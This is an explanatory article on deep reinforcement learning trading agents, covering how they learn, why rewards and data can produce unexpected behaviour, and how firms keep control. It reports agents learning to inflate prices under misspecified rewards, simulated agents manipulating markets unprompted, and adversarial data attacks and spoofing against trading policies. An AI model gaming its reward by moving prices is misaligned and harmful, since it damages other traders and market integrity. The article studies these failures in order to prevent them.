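# Deep reinforcement learning trading agents: market accidents and the limits of human control

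## How a deep reinforcement learning trading agent works and what firms use it for

A deep reinforcement learning trading agent is a computer program that sends orders to a financial market according to a rule it has learned by trial and error. Its designers choose what information it receives, which orders it may send and what score it should maximise, but they do not specify which order to send in each situation. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. "Deep" means that a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, stores what the program has learned.

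Automated trading is well established. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, estimated in 2023 that algorithms executed roughly 70% of transactions on the Dutch share and exchange-traded derivatives markets. A conventional trading algorithm follows a rule that people wrote, even if it uses a machine-learned forecast. A reinforcement learning agent learns its own rule, so its owner finds out what it does largely by watching it. In simulated markets, learning agents have manipulated prices and stopped competing with one another without being told to. Trading firms respond that their live systems operate under human supervision and within limits that no agent can override.

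### The market in which the agent trades

Most electronic markets run on an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that are standing at a given moment. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Shares buyers want | Price | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| | €10.04 | 500 |
| | €10.02 | 300 |
| | €10.01 | 200 |
| 300 | €9.99 | |
| 500 | €9.98 | |
| 400 | €9.97 | |

If the highest bid is €9.99 and the lowest asking price is €10.01, traders call the two-cent gap the spread and the halfway point, €10.00, the midpoint.

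A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. Someone who enters a limit order to buy 100 shares at €9.99 joins the queue behind earlier orders for 300 shares at that price, and gets the shares only if enough sellers come down to it. The order may wait all day, and its sender can cancel it. A market order states only a quantity and trades at once against the best offers in the book. A market order to buy 600 shares takes 200 at €10.01, 300 at €10.02 and 100 at €10.04, for a total of €6,012, or an average of €10.02 a share.

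That purchase has also raised the midpoint to €10.015, and the cheapest remaining offer is now €10.04. A price change caused by a trader's own orders is called market impact. The buyer paid two cents a share more than the original midpoint, a cost that brokers call slippage, and a buyer who still needed 60,000 shares would now face worse prices. Large investors and their brokers therefore split big orders into small ones and spread them over time.

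Market impact also affects a learning program's input, because the program's own orders change the prices it receives a moment later. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body for wholesale markets, describes a hypothetical agent that treats a price movement caused by its own orders as a trading signal. The agent responds by trading faster, which pushes the price further.

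Market makers are traders who post offers to both buy and sell. A market maker that buys 100 shares at €9.99 and sells them at €10.01 earns €2. But it risks trading with someone better informed. If bad news arrives just after the purchase and the price drops to €9.90, the market maker has lost €9. Economists call this risk adverse selection, and market makers protect themselves against it by widening the spread between their prices or withdrawing their offers.

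### The learning loop

A trading agent might have to sell 10,000 shares for a pension fund before the market closes. Every few seconds it receives a state, a set of numbers such as the shares left to sell, the minutes left, the spread and the quantities at each price in the order book. It then selects an action from a list set by its designers: sell 100 shares with a market order, post 100 at the best asking price, or wait. The market moves, and the agent receives a reward, which might be the proceeds of a sale measured against the starting price. It then receives a new state, and the loop repeats. The policy is the rule that links states to actions. Training runs the loop many thousands of times, adjusting the policy to increase the total reward.

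An action can pay well now and badly later. Selling 5,000 shares in one go brings in a lot of money at once, but it drives down the price of the other 5,000. The agent therefore needs an estimate of long-run reward. Q-learning is a common way to build one. The economist Itay Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes its simplest form, a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, where each entry is the payoff to expect from that action in that state. After every step the program corrects one entry:

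Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here, s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry among the actions available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Both α and γ lie between 0 and 1.

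Suppose the table's entry for posting 100 shares at the best asking price when the spread is narrow is 2.0. The agent posts the shares, receives a reward of 1.0, and reaches a state whose best entry is 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.9, this experience implies a value of 1.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, which is 1.7 more than the current entry. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the entry by a tenth of that difference, to 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. Repeating the same experience would raise it to about 2.32, and further repetitions would move it closer to 3.7.

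A learning rate of 1 would have replaced the entry with 3.7, erasing the estimate built up from earlier trades. That would be risky in a market, where a single trade can turn out well by luck. The 3.0 in the calculation is also an estimate from elsewhere in the table, so an error in one entry can spread to others.

During training, the program sometimes takes actions other than the one with the highest estimated value, to collect evidence about them. Researchers call this exploration. As Goldstein explains, the program generally explores less often as its estimates become more reliable.

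### From a table to a neural network

A table works only when there are few states. If the state is only the quantities at ten price levels, each sorted into ten size bands, there are already ten billion states, and the agent will never visit most of them. Real systems use far more inputs. According to RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival*, a company statement from November 2022, one of the Canadian bank's trading algorithms uses more than 300 data inputs. Even if each input could only be high or low, the table would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

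Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. A deep Q-network takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs an estimated value for each possible action. The training program computes the same target as before, 3.7 in the example, and then shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly to bring its output closer to the target. Designers usually store past steps and have the training program draw random samples from them, so that the last few minutes of trading do not dominate training. They also compute the targets with a second copy of the network that they update only occasionally, because the targets would otherwise move with every correction.

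Deep Q-networks suit short lists of actions. Agents that set prices or order sizes choose from a continuous range, so designers often use actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor takes the state as input and outputs either a probability for each action or a number, such as the size of the next order. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the state. Suppose the critic valued the present state at 2.0, and the next step brought a reward of 1.0 and led to a state worth 3.0. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the outcome beat the estimate by 1.7. The training program then makes that action more likely in similar states and raises the critic's estimate. An outcome below the estimate has the opposite effect.

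A network lets the firm's agent act in states it has never met, because it treats them much like the states nearest to them. But a network is harder to interpret than a table. Anyone can look up a table entry and correct it without affecting the others, whereas a single correction to a network can change its estimates for many states, and no single number in the network explains an order.

A neural network can produce very different outputs from similar inputs. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described an image-recognition experiment in which a change to the pixels too small for people to see made a network label a panda a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asked, but did not establish, whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell".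 Hall added that if a signal did flip, a person watching could hardly tell whether it was an error or a response to real information in the prices.

### How a learned policy differs from a written rule

A trading algorithm can use machine learning extensively and still follow a written rule. In 2022, the AFM examined trading algorithms and found models that used thousands of inputs to forecast an instrument's price. In the AFM's simplified diagram, the algorithm then follows an easily understood rule and buys if the forecast is above the current price. The rule allows only a few actions. The forecasting models use supervised learning, which means they learn from past examples with known answers.

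AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* gives the example of a market maker that trains an agent to choose the price level at which to post an order, from the best level in the order book down to the hundredth. When the book was in its current state in the past, a buy order at the fifth-best level contributed most to profitable runs, so the agent posts one there. Nobody at the firm wrote a rule specifying that level. If a supervisor asks why the order went there, the immediate answer is that this choice was profitable in training.

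Goldstein correctly notes that these algorithms find their own strategies rather than following instructions from the people who deploy them. But people still choose the inputs, the permitted actions, the reward and the data, and they can place limits between the agent and the exchange. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the regulator AFM ties market integrity to human choices about a model's objectives, constraints, data and surroundings. These choices shape behaviour only indirectly, so a firm can get every one of them roughly right and still be surprised by what the agent does.

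### How much the agent may decide

A firm first chooses how much discretion to give the agent. With the least discretion, the agent only supplies a signal, such as an estimate of how easily a share will trade in the next minute, and a person or a conventional algorithm decides how to use it. FMSB says such inputs are the most common use of AI in trading. In its example, an algorithm tries to match the day's average price, using AI models to forecast prices and volumes and ordinary code to split the order and send the pieces. Hall understood in 2024 that firms were using deep learning to search for signals and running them in simpler, more predictable algorithms, which Hall considered the less dangerous approach. Forecasting alone rarely needs reinforcement learning, which is more useful when one action affects the next.

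In execution, a portfolio manager decides to sell, say, 10,000 shares, and the agent chooses when, on which exchange and with what kind of order. The manager's instruction, called the parent order, limits the damage the agent can do, because a properly confined agent cannot sell more than 10,000 shares or start buying. It can still sell too fast or at poor prices. FMSB points out that a single choice between exchanges is not complex, but that a system may make such choices at great scale and speed.

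An agent that quotes prices as a market maker has wider discretion. It sets the prices at which the firm will buy and sell, and the quantities, but the firm's holdings depend on which quotes other traders accept. FMSB analyzes a hypothetical case in which two dealers separately use reinforcement learning agents to quote corporate bonds with little human input. It rates the potential for harm to the market as high, but says the types of risk are the same as for any highly automated strategy.

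The most autonomous agents choose their own trades. Hall calls systems that both select and carry out strategies "deep trading agents". No parent order restricts what they buy or sell, so only the firm's position and loss limits constrain them.

FMSB argues that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, not from the AI technique. The argument is sound but limited, because the label on a task can mislead. In another of FMSB's illustrations, a currency dealer's reinforcement learning model produces "recommendations" on pricing and execution. The trading system acts on them once they pass automatic limits, without a person reviewing each one. If only a size or price limit can block a recommendation, it is in effect an order. A firm that wants to know how much an agent decides should therefore ask who or what can reject its output.

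### Whether the agent keeps learning after release

The firm can freeze the network before it goes live. A frozen agent still reacts to every change in the order book, but the policy behind its reactions stays the same. The firm can also retrain the agent from time to time and test each new version before releasing it, or let the agent keep updating itself from live trades.

Company descriptions tend to leave unclear which of these options a system uses. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, an undated page from the bank's AI research institute, says that Aiden, RBC's trading platform, learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts to changing conditions in real time. The 2022 statement describes gaining experience in real time, within guardrails. Either description would fit a system that updates itself with every trade, but companies might use much the same wording for a frozen policy that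 responds to new inputs and is retrained later.

An agent that keeps learning while it trades is much harder to control than one frozen after training. Tests of a frozen agent remain informative as long as the market resembles the one in the tests, but an agent that keeps learning moves away from the version that passed. Hall warned that continued learning makes a model more adaptable but risks making it respond too strongly to new information. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, new training overwrites older lessons. The AFM warns that later training can also erode safeguards learned earlier, and it suggests that firms keep records of model versions, retraining and changes of objective. Exploration is also riskier in a live market, because an experimental order that would cost nothing in a simulator puts the firm's or a client's money at risk.

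Freezing is not free either. Markets change, and a policy that cannot learn slowly goes out of date.

### Why firms want such agents

Brokers have the clearest reason to use trading agents, because they earn thin margins on executing clients' orders and market impact is a large, hidden part of clients' costs. *Artificial intelligence in EU securities markets* (2023), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, describes how traders and brokers use AI to optimise execution. According to The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*, ESMA added that impact is notoriously hard to model for less liquid securities, because few comparable past trades exist. The same lack of data makes it hard to train an agent for these securities, where the need for one is greatest.

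Older execution algorithms often follow a fixed schedule, such as trading in proportion to the usual volume at each time of day. A learned policy can sell faster when there are many buyers and slow down when they leave. WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021) attributed the project to the bank's concerns about slippage and about volatile periods that could disrupt even the best historical models. It described the platform, launched in the autumn of 2020, as the result of ten years' work, half of it experimentation with deep learning.

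Market makers hope for better forecasts of short-term prices and order flow. According to the AFM, a market maker that trades less often against someone better informed can quote a narrower spread and stay in the market when prices swing, which lowers costs for everyone else. The regulator also sees competitive advantage shifting from speed towards the quality of models and the computing power behind them, which puts pressure on firms that would rather wait. Hall noted similar pressure from investors, who move their capital away from traders who fall behind and into whatever performs best.

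There is little public evidence on the size of these gains. The AFM writes only that self-learning models "may" achieve better average prices than static strategies, and the claims about Aiden's gains come from the bank that sells it.

### Who uses them now

Only a few years ago, almost no trading firms used reinforcement learning. In 2023 the AFM reported on four major proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money. All four used machine learning but none used reinforcement learning, although some expected to adopt it soon. In June 2024 Giulio Bagattini (2024), an ESMA staff member, still described self-updating methods such as reinforcement learning as "rare in practice".

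In the first half of 2025, 13 of the 323 firms that answered a Dutch survey used reinforcement learning, according to AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026). They made up 29% of the firms that used any machine learning, while 80% of those firms used supervised learning. The 13 firms did not necessarily have trading agents, because the survey also covered fund managers, depositaries and trading venues, and the AFM did not say what they used the technique for. Proprietary traders were well ahead of most other firms in using AI generally. Of the 36 that replied, 26 used AI or planned to within a year, and 65% of that group used it to tune the parameters of trading algorithms. The survey sample differs too much from the four firms of 2022 to give a growth rate.

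Few firms in the EU appear to use AI for algorithmic trading. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 728 responses and 836 reported uses of AI, including projects still in development. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together about 1.6% of the total. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop.

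The 13 trading uses are probably a minimum. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* noted that ESMA asked each firm for no more than three main uses. A third of the respondents had ten staff or fewer, and only eight were Dutch, although Amsterdam has a relatively large number of proprietary traders. Six days before presenting these figures, ESMA (2026) cited the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading as a reason for new guidance to supervisors. The figures and that statement can both be true if a small number of specialised firms use AI heavily and mostly for forecasts.

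In 2026, FMSB reported, based on discussions with its members, that no market-facing AI system operates without human supervision. The AFM, a regulator, wrote the same year that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is "not widespread" and that people normally design the approvals around such systems. FMSB's members run these systems and have an interest in saying they are supervised, so the AFM's agreement adds some support, though it too describes its study as exploratory.

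RBC's Aiden remains the clearest named example of deep reinforcement learning in live use. The bank offers it to clients for executing orders, and a Risk.net article, *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, described plans to extend it from shares to currencies and interest rates. Outsiders know little beyond such announcements, and Goldstein observes that no available data show which market participants rely on which algorithms. Public evidence indicates that some firms trade with reinforcement learning, most visibly to execute orders, but their number and share of trading volume are unknown.

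### Market accidents and effective control

A market accident is serious, unintended harm from automated trading, whether to the firm, to other traders or to the working of the market. An execution agent causes one if it sells a large holding in one minute when its owner expected the sale to take all afternoon, making the price fall sharply for everyone. The market maker's €9 loss on an unlucky purchase was an ordinary loss, because it had accepted that risk. Harm is unintended if the people responsible did not mean it to happen. If an agent learns to mislead other traders, the resulting harm is therefore an accident unless someone trained it for that purpose, which would be misconduct.

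Effective control means that the people responsible for an agent can foresee roughly what it will do, notice when it does something else, and stop it in time. A firm needs all three abilities, because a switch that cancels every order is of little use if nobody realises when to press it.

How much foresight "roughly" requires is disputed. FMSB expects practical limits on explaining the inner workings of complex models, and would have firms focus on monitoring outputs and setting independent limits on orders. Hall goes further, arguing that a manager who uses a complex model instead of a simple one must understand it better than a simplified approximation allows, and is responsible for any harm that arises from the gap between the model and the approximation. FMSB's approach works well for problems a limit can measure, such as an order that is too large or far from the market price, but less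 well for a series of small, correctly priced orders that mislead other traders only in combination. To notice such a pattern, a supervisor needs some prior idea of how the agent normally trades.

Whether a supervisor can stop an agent in time depends on how fast the agent trades. Suppose an agent sends 50 orders a second for 100 shares each, and its supervisor needs 40 seconds to understand an alarm and another 20 to shut the agent down. By then the agent has sent 3,000 orders for a total of 300,000 shares. An agent that sends one 100-share order every 15 minutes would send at most one order in that minute.

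## Training the agent: how its reward and its data produce unexpected behaviour

A firm chooses a trading agent's reward and training data, and then gets whatever policy the training program finds. Hall distinguishes model failure, in which a model does not do what its makers asked, from model misspecification, in which it does what they asked but they asked for the wrong thing. More training may fix a model failure, but it tends to make misspecification worse because a better-trained agent pursues the wrong goal more efficiently.

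### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

Suppose a firm rewards its agent for any rise in the market value of its cash and shares. The agent holds 1,000 shares and buys 100 more, which lifts the price by €0.50. The old shares are now worth €500 more. The agent paid on average about €0.25 above the starting price for the new ones, so they gain €25. The agent receives a reward of €525 solely because its own purchase moved the price. When the price falls back, the 1,100 shares lose €550, leaving the firm €25 worse off than before the purchase.

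Whether the agent learns to avoid this trade depends on settings that look harmless. If training weights all rewards equally, the later loss outweighs the gain, and the trade correctly appears to cost €25. If the discount factor is instead 0.9 per step and the price takes ten steps to fall back, the loss counts for only 35% of its size, about €192, and the trade appears to earn €333. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, it appears to earn about €28. If each training episode ends at the market's close, before the price has fallen back, the agent never experiences the loss.

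In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) rewarded their simulated traders for the change in the value of their cash plus holdings, measured at the latest market price. The traders never had to sell to realise a profit. This design is useful because it gives feedback at every step. With a single reward at the end of the day, the training program would have to determine which of thousands of orders produced it.

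A firm can catch the fault by running a simulated market twice with the same random events, once with the agent's orders and once without. It then values the agent's holdings at the prices from the second run, so the purchase of 100 shares scores −€25 immediately.

### What the usual remedies miss

Designers often add a penalty for risk, such as a charge that grows with the square of the holding. To cancel the false gain of €525, the charge at every step would have to be €0.0025 times the square of the number of shares. Just keeping the original 1,000 shares would then cost the agent €2,500 a step, so it would learn to hold almost nothing. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), a study of high-frequency trading agents, reports a similar problem. Under some rewards, the best policy seemed to be never to trade, since that guarantees no losses. The market-making agent already chose not to trade most of the time,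 and an inventory penalty made it trade even less.

A cap on the agent's holding limits the damage but does not remove the incentive. Under a cap of 1,000 shares, an agent holding 900 could still buy 100, push the price up by €0.50 and record a gain of €475.

A stricter remedy is to count profit only after the agent has sold everything, so that paper gains earn no reward. This works if selling pushes the price down as far as buying pushed it up, but in real markets it may not. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which price impact grows more slowly than trade size, as empirical studies have found. In their simulation, a trade twenty times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. Twenty small purchases therefore raise the price much more than one sale of the same total size lowers it.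 A trader can profit by buying slowly and selling everything at once, as long as the quantities are small enough that the direct cost of the big sale is less than the gain.

The agent had to start and finish with no shares. After 500 training episodes of 21 steps each, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. Any profit from this pattern is cash, so a reward rule that counts only closed positions would count all of it.

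It is less clear how much the agent worked out for itself, because the published reward for each step rises with the amount bought. Tsaknaki and colleagues give this as the reason the agent bought first, and when they reversed the sign, it sold first. In 1,000 test runs at each of three levels of volatility, its average profit was statistically distinguishable from zero at the two lower levels but not at the highest, the only one estimated from real share prices. That test could easily have missed a small profit, since even a manipulation strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market failed it. The experiment supports only the conclusion that requiring a flat position at the end does not by itself make manipulation unprofitable.

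Other designers combine many reward terms, hoping each will cover a gap left by the rest. Zou and Siebers (2025), in *StockMARL*, used ten weights, which they set by trial and error. In the short-term performance part of their reward, the win rate has a weight of 0.4 and profit or loss has 0.3. A strategy that wins a little almost every day but very occasionally loses a huge amount would score well on the win rate, which has the larger weight.

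Firms can test a reward before they train an agent. They can write down a few strategies they would never want, such as doing nothing or buying to inflate the value of existing holdings, and calculate how the reward would score each one. If any of them outscores a sensible strategy, the reward is wrong.

### A correct reward may not be enough

Even if the reward describes exactly what the firm wants, training may not find a policy that achieves it. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested this in a game whose best trading rule was already known mathematically. A broker takes orders from clients, some of whom know more than the broker does, and decides how fast to offset the resulting position in the open market. They derived the reward from the broker's true payoff, checked numerically that the two matched, and then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation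 (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

One type of network came close to the best rule when no uninformed clients sent orders, but when such orders arrived at random, it earned an average payoff of −7.06, against 0.13 for the best rule. The network was probably large enough, because one of the same design learned the right actions well when Wong and Campajola supplied them directly, although they ran that check only without random orders. The critic seems a more likely source of the problem. When they compared two nearby actions at 120 test states, the critic rated the better one higher in 51.7% of cases, which is close to chance.

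They also multiplied the reward by 100. This cannot change which policy is best, just as counting pay in cents cannot change which job pays more. Yet the payoff fell in all five training runs, and the average dropped from −5.75 to −34.99. A firm that changes the currency or units of its reward should therefore treat the resulting agent as a new one.

*Beyond Model Capacity* (Lin, Yeh and Kao, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment on real share prices. The study used PPO to train 100 agents on data from 2016 to 2021. Each agent held 15 of 103 Taiwanese shares each day, and its reward was its daily return after trading costs, compared with that of an equal-weight portfolio. On the training data itself, the typical agent scored −10.98, while a typical portfolio of 15 random shares, bought once and held, scored +0.92.

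Lin and colleagues then taught networks to imitate a simple momentum rule, which holds the 15 shares that have risen most over the past 60 days, and used PPO to train eight of these networks further. The typical score, which PPO was supposed to raise, fell from +0.89 to −8.40. Exploration may explain part of the fall. The random variation that PPO adds during training more than doubled the networks' daily trading, from 21.5% to 49.9% of the portfolio. The extra trades cost money without any benefit, since they hardly changed which shares the networks held on average.

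Both experiments suggest easy checks for a firm. It can train its agent on a simplified market with a known solution and measure how far the agent falls short of it. It can also compare the agent's training score with those of a few trivial strategies. An agent that scores lower than a random portfolio has not learned its task, even if its profit looks large in a rising market.

### Replayed prices and simulated markets

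Replaying recorded prices is the cheapest way to train an agent. In the €525 trade, the recorded price would not react to the purchase, so the agent could not learn to inflate it. For the same reason, the agent cannot learn what its own orders cost. If it sells 10,000 shares at once, it receives the recorded price for all of them, and the sale does not affect the next price.

Designers usually add a fee, often a flat 0.1% of the value traded, which charges the same rate whatever the size of the order. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, compared this fee with a model in which doubling an order quadruples its impact cost. They trained five algorithms on the shares of the NASDAQ 100 index. With default settings, an agent using the TD3 algorithm traded 19% of its portfolio a day under the flat fee, costing about $200,000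 a day. Under the impact model it traded 1% a day, costing $8,000. Its total return in the test period fell only from 22% to 18%, so most of the trading under the flat fee had achieved little.

The cost model also changed which algorithm looked better. After tuning, PPO returned 34% under the flat fee and TD3 returned 24%. Under the impact model, PPO fell to 25% and TD3 rose to 30%. A firm that relied on the flat fee would have picked PPO, which is less suited to a market where costs rise with trade size.

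An impact formula still leaves out the reactions of other traders. A simulated market includes only the reactions its designers thought of. Zhu and colleagues' market had 563 rule-based traders and a market maker. Price bubbles grew when five "herding" traders chased a rising price, and burst because the designers barred those five from trading after a fixed time. Unlike real bubbles, they all ended for the same reason. StockMARL has six types of rule-based trader, from day traders to cautious investors. Zou and Siebers report that their agent did better by observing these traders than comparable models did by learning from price history. This result supports training agents in simulation, although the agent has not practised with any other type of trader.

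A firm can check whether a test accounts for market impact by multiplying all the agent's orders by ten. If profit also rises tenfold, the test ignores the effect of order size on price. In a simulated market, the firm can also change the mix of traders and see whether the agent still makes a profit.

### Losses missing from the data

Suppose a strategy earns €1 on an ordinary day but has a 0.001 probability each day of losing €1,200. Its true average is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,200, or about −€0.20 a day. The chance that 500 days of trading, about two years, contain no such loss is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Most two-year histories would therefore show a profit every day. A history with exactly one loss would show an average of −€1.40 a day, underestimating the true average. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, the firm would need about 3,000 days, or twelve years, of data, and prices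 from twelve years ago may be a poor guide to today's market.

More training does not solve this, because replaying the same 500 days a thousand times adds no new days. Reinforcement learning may even make the problem worse. The training program searches for the strategy that earned the most in the data, so it tends to select strategies whose losses happen to be missing over those whose losses are recorded.

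Price histories can also systematically leave out losses. All 103 shares in the Taiwanese experiment had a price on all 2,561 days, so no company in the data had collapsed and left the exchange. Lin and colleagues noticed this and simulated failures by removing 5, 10 or 20 shares on random days, at losses of 30% to 100%. The return from buying and holding all the shares fell from 240% to as little as 175%. The trained agents still mostly returned less than this benchmark, so the main result held, but the original returns were too high for both the agents and the benchmark.

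Inserting invented disasters in this way is the most direct check for missing losses. The firm has to choose how often the disasters occur and how bad they are, and it can learn little about either from the historical data.

### Overfitting

An agent overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. Its performance usually keeps improving on the training data while getting worse on new data. Abbade and Costa saw this in a version of their experiment that let agents borrow money and bet on falling prices. As PPO trained for longer, its return rose slightly on the training data and declined on unseen data. A firm can catch this kind of overfitting by setting some data aside and tracking performance on both sets during training.

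Overfitting through the firm's own choices is harder to see. Developers try many settings and keep the version that does best on validation data, which they set aside from training. With enough attempts, some version will do well there by luck. Lin and colleagues therefore reserved a third period, from January 2025 to July 2026, for a final test. They varied eight settings one at a time, picked the version with the best validation score and trained 100 new agents with it. Tuning raised the typical validation result from 6.0 to 13.3 percentage points above the benchmark. In the final test, 35 of the 100 tuned agents beat buying and holding, compared with 29 of the 100 original agents, a difference that chance could easily produce. Tuning also made the validation score less informative. Validation and test results were weakly correlated among the original agents (0.25) and almost uncorrelated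 among the tuned ones (0.02).

They had also included a control in the tuning round by training the unchanged version again. Retraining alone produced 8.2 of the 13.4 points by which the winning version had seemed to improve on the original. Any firm can run the same check, and if retraining without any change produces most of an apparent improvement, then most of that improvement was luck.

The final test also shows why the choice of comparison matters:

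| Strategy, January 2025 to July 2026 | Return after costs | Beat buying and holding |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | +308% | yes |
| Buying and holding all 103 shares | +240% | – |
| Trained agents (median) | +190% | 29 of 100 |
| Random portfolios with the same amount of trading (median) | +189% | 23 of 200 |

The agents returned 190% in eighteen months, but picking shares at random with the same amount of trading earned practically the same, so they showed no clear skill at choosing shares. The shares they held beat the average by 0.015% a day, while their trading cost them 0.028% a day.

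### Different results from the same recipe

Training starts from a random network and uses random exploration. A number called the seed controls this randomness, and two runs with different seeds can produce very different policies. In the Taiwanese experiment, even five runs with identical code, data, settings and seed finished anywhere from 83 percentage points below the benchmark to 307 above it. The seed fixed the starting network but not the order in which the graphics processor did its arithmetic, and that order affects the last decimal places. Lin and colleagues suggest, though they did not measure it, that these tiny differences changed which shares made the top 15, which changed the data for the next update, and so on through 1,200 episodes.

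A test result describes one trained network and is weak evidence of how another network trained the same way will behave. A firm that tests an agent and then retrains it "unchanged" before release is therefore releasing an untested agent. It should store the exact network it tested and release that one. Forcing the processor to do its arithmetic in a fixed order makes a training run repeatable but somewhat slower, and it does not reduce the differences between seeds.

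Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs than developers usually make. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning outside finance, calculates that showing a real gain of five percentage points takes about 16 runs of each version, and a gain of two points about 99. Those figures correspond to a standard deviation of about five points between runs. With a standard deviation of 50 points, which is small compared with the Taiwanese results, the same formula requires about 1,570 runs of each version to show a five-point gain. Developers commonly compare five runs, which is far too few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of video-game benchmarks in which, more than half the time, comparisons of that size found improvements that did not exist.

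The survey also describes a better summary, which averages the runs after discarding the best and worst quarters. This helps a researcher who wants to know which algorithm is generally better. But a firm worried about accidents should look hardest at the worst quarter, because the network it releases might behave like one of those runs.

### When the market changes

An agent can learn the right lesson from its training data and still be wrong later because the market has changed. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it is used in. From 2016 to 2021, for example, the momentum rule returned 299% after costs, less than the 349% from an equal-weight portfolio, so an agent trained on those years should have learned to avoid the rule. In the test period, the rule returned 308% and the equal-weight portfolio returned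 219%.

Zhu and colleagues studied a sharper change by training five agents in their simulated market, with bubbles in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the scenarios. They then tested each agent in 1,000 scenarios designed to produce bubbles. The agent trained without bubbles made an average profit of 45% of its starting cash, and the one trained only on bubbles made 99%. Profits varied enormously for all five agents. The standard deviation for the agent trained without bubbles was 275% of starting cash, so it could still have made ruinous losses in single runs despite its average profit.

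The inexperienced agent also fed bubbles, because it had learned to follow short-term trends and so bought as prices rose. Bubbles lasted 68 minutes on average with this agent and 50 minutes with the most experienced one, which tended to trade against the trend. Distribution shift can therefore harm other traders as well as the firm.

One remedy is to train the agent under harder conditions. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) trains it against a second program that alters economic conditions, while a generator produces artificial market data to match. The agent has to find a policy that holds up under the worst conditions the second program can create. This exposes the agent to a wider range of markets, but the second program can alter only the conditions its designers let it control, so the agent may still be unprepared for a change in exchange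 rules or in the behaviour of rival algorithms.

Before releasing an agent, a firm can leave a whole type of market out of training, such as every period of falling prices, and then test the agent on it. An average over all test days would hide a failure in that type of market. The test shows whether the agent becomes cautious or reckless in an unfamiliar market, though it does not predict what the next one will look like.

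### Forgetting

A firm can also respond to change by letting the agent keep learning, but new lessons may then overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on stored past steps protects the old lessons only while those steps remain in storage. An agent that acts once a second for eight and a half hours a day and keeps its last million steps replaces its entire store in about 33 trading days, so it no longer trains on a crash from two months ago.

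*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three defences against forgetting. Designers can freeze some layers of the network, mix old data into new training, or discourage changes to the adjustable numbers that mattered most for earlier tasks. None of these is guaranteed to work. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which concerns machines rather than markets, reports that the third method reduced forgetting in an experiment, but the agent still got worse at old tasks as it learned new ones, and adjusting the method's settings helped little. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have not yet measured how forgetting depends on the similarity between old and new tasks. A firm therefore cannot tell from the size of a market change how much its agent will forget by adapting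 to it.

The firm can measure the loss afterwards by keeping a fixed library of past situations, including crashes, trading halts and days with very few buyers, and running every updated version through it before release. If the new version trades a past crash very differently from the old one, the firm should find out why. An agent that updates itself after every trade leaves no time for this, which is a strong argument for updating in batches.

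### Small and hostile changes to the inputs

A policy can also fail in a familiar market because its information is slightly wrong or late. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of making trades a day after the decision. The momentum rule's return fell from 308% to 215%, below the benchmark. With the same delay, five of the six tested networks that had learned to imitate the rule still beat the benchmark, but the sixth returned only 92%. Networks that imitate the same rule can thus differ greatly in how well they tolerate a delay, and a test without the delay would not show this difference.

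Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, deliberately altered the market data reaching two trading agents based on deep Q-networks, aiming for changes too small for a person or an ordinary alarm to notice. The simpler agent could only buy one share, sell it or wait. The more effective of two methods changed its action in 66% of 31,779 attempts. The other agent chose among 181 actions, and the same method switched it between buying, selling and waiting in only 6 of 242 attempts. That count excludes changes in the size or terms of an order, and the agent's total reward still fell.

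These attackers knew every detail of the networks and could tamper with the data feed. An outsider would rarely have either advantage. But anyone can change an agent's inputs by placing real orders. One way is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. Faghan and colleagues also found that delivering data one step late, which requires no knowledge of the network, could reduce an agent's reward.

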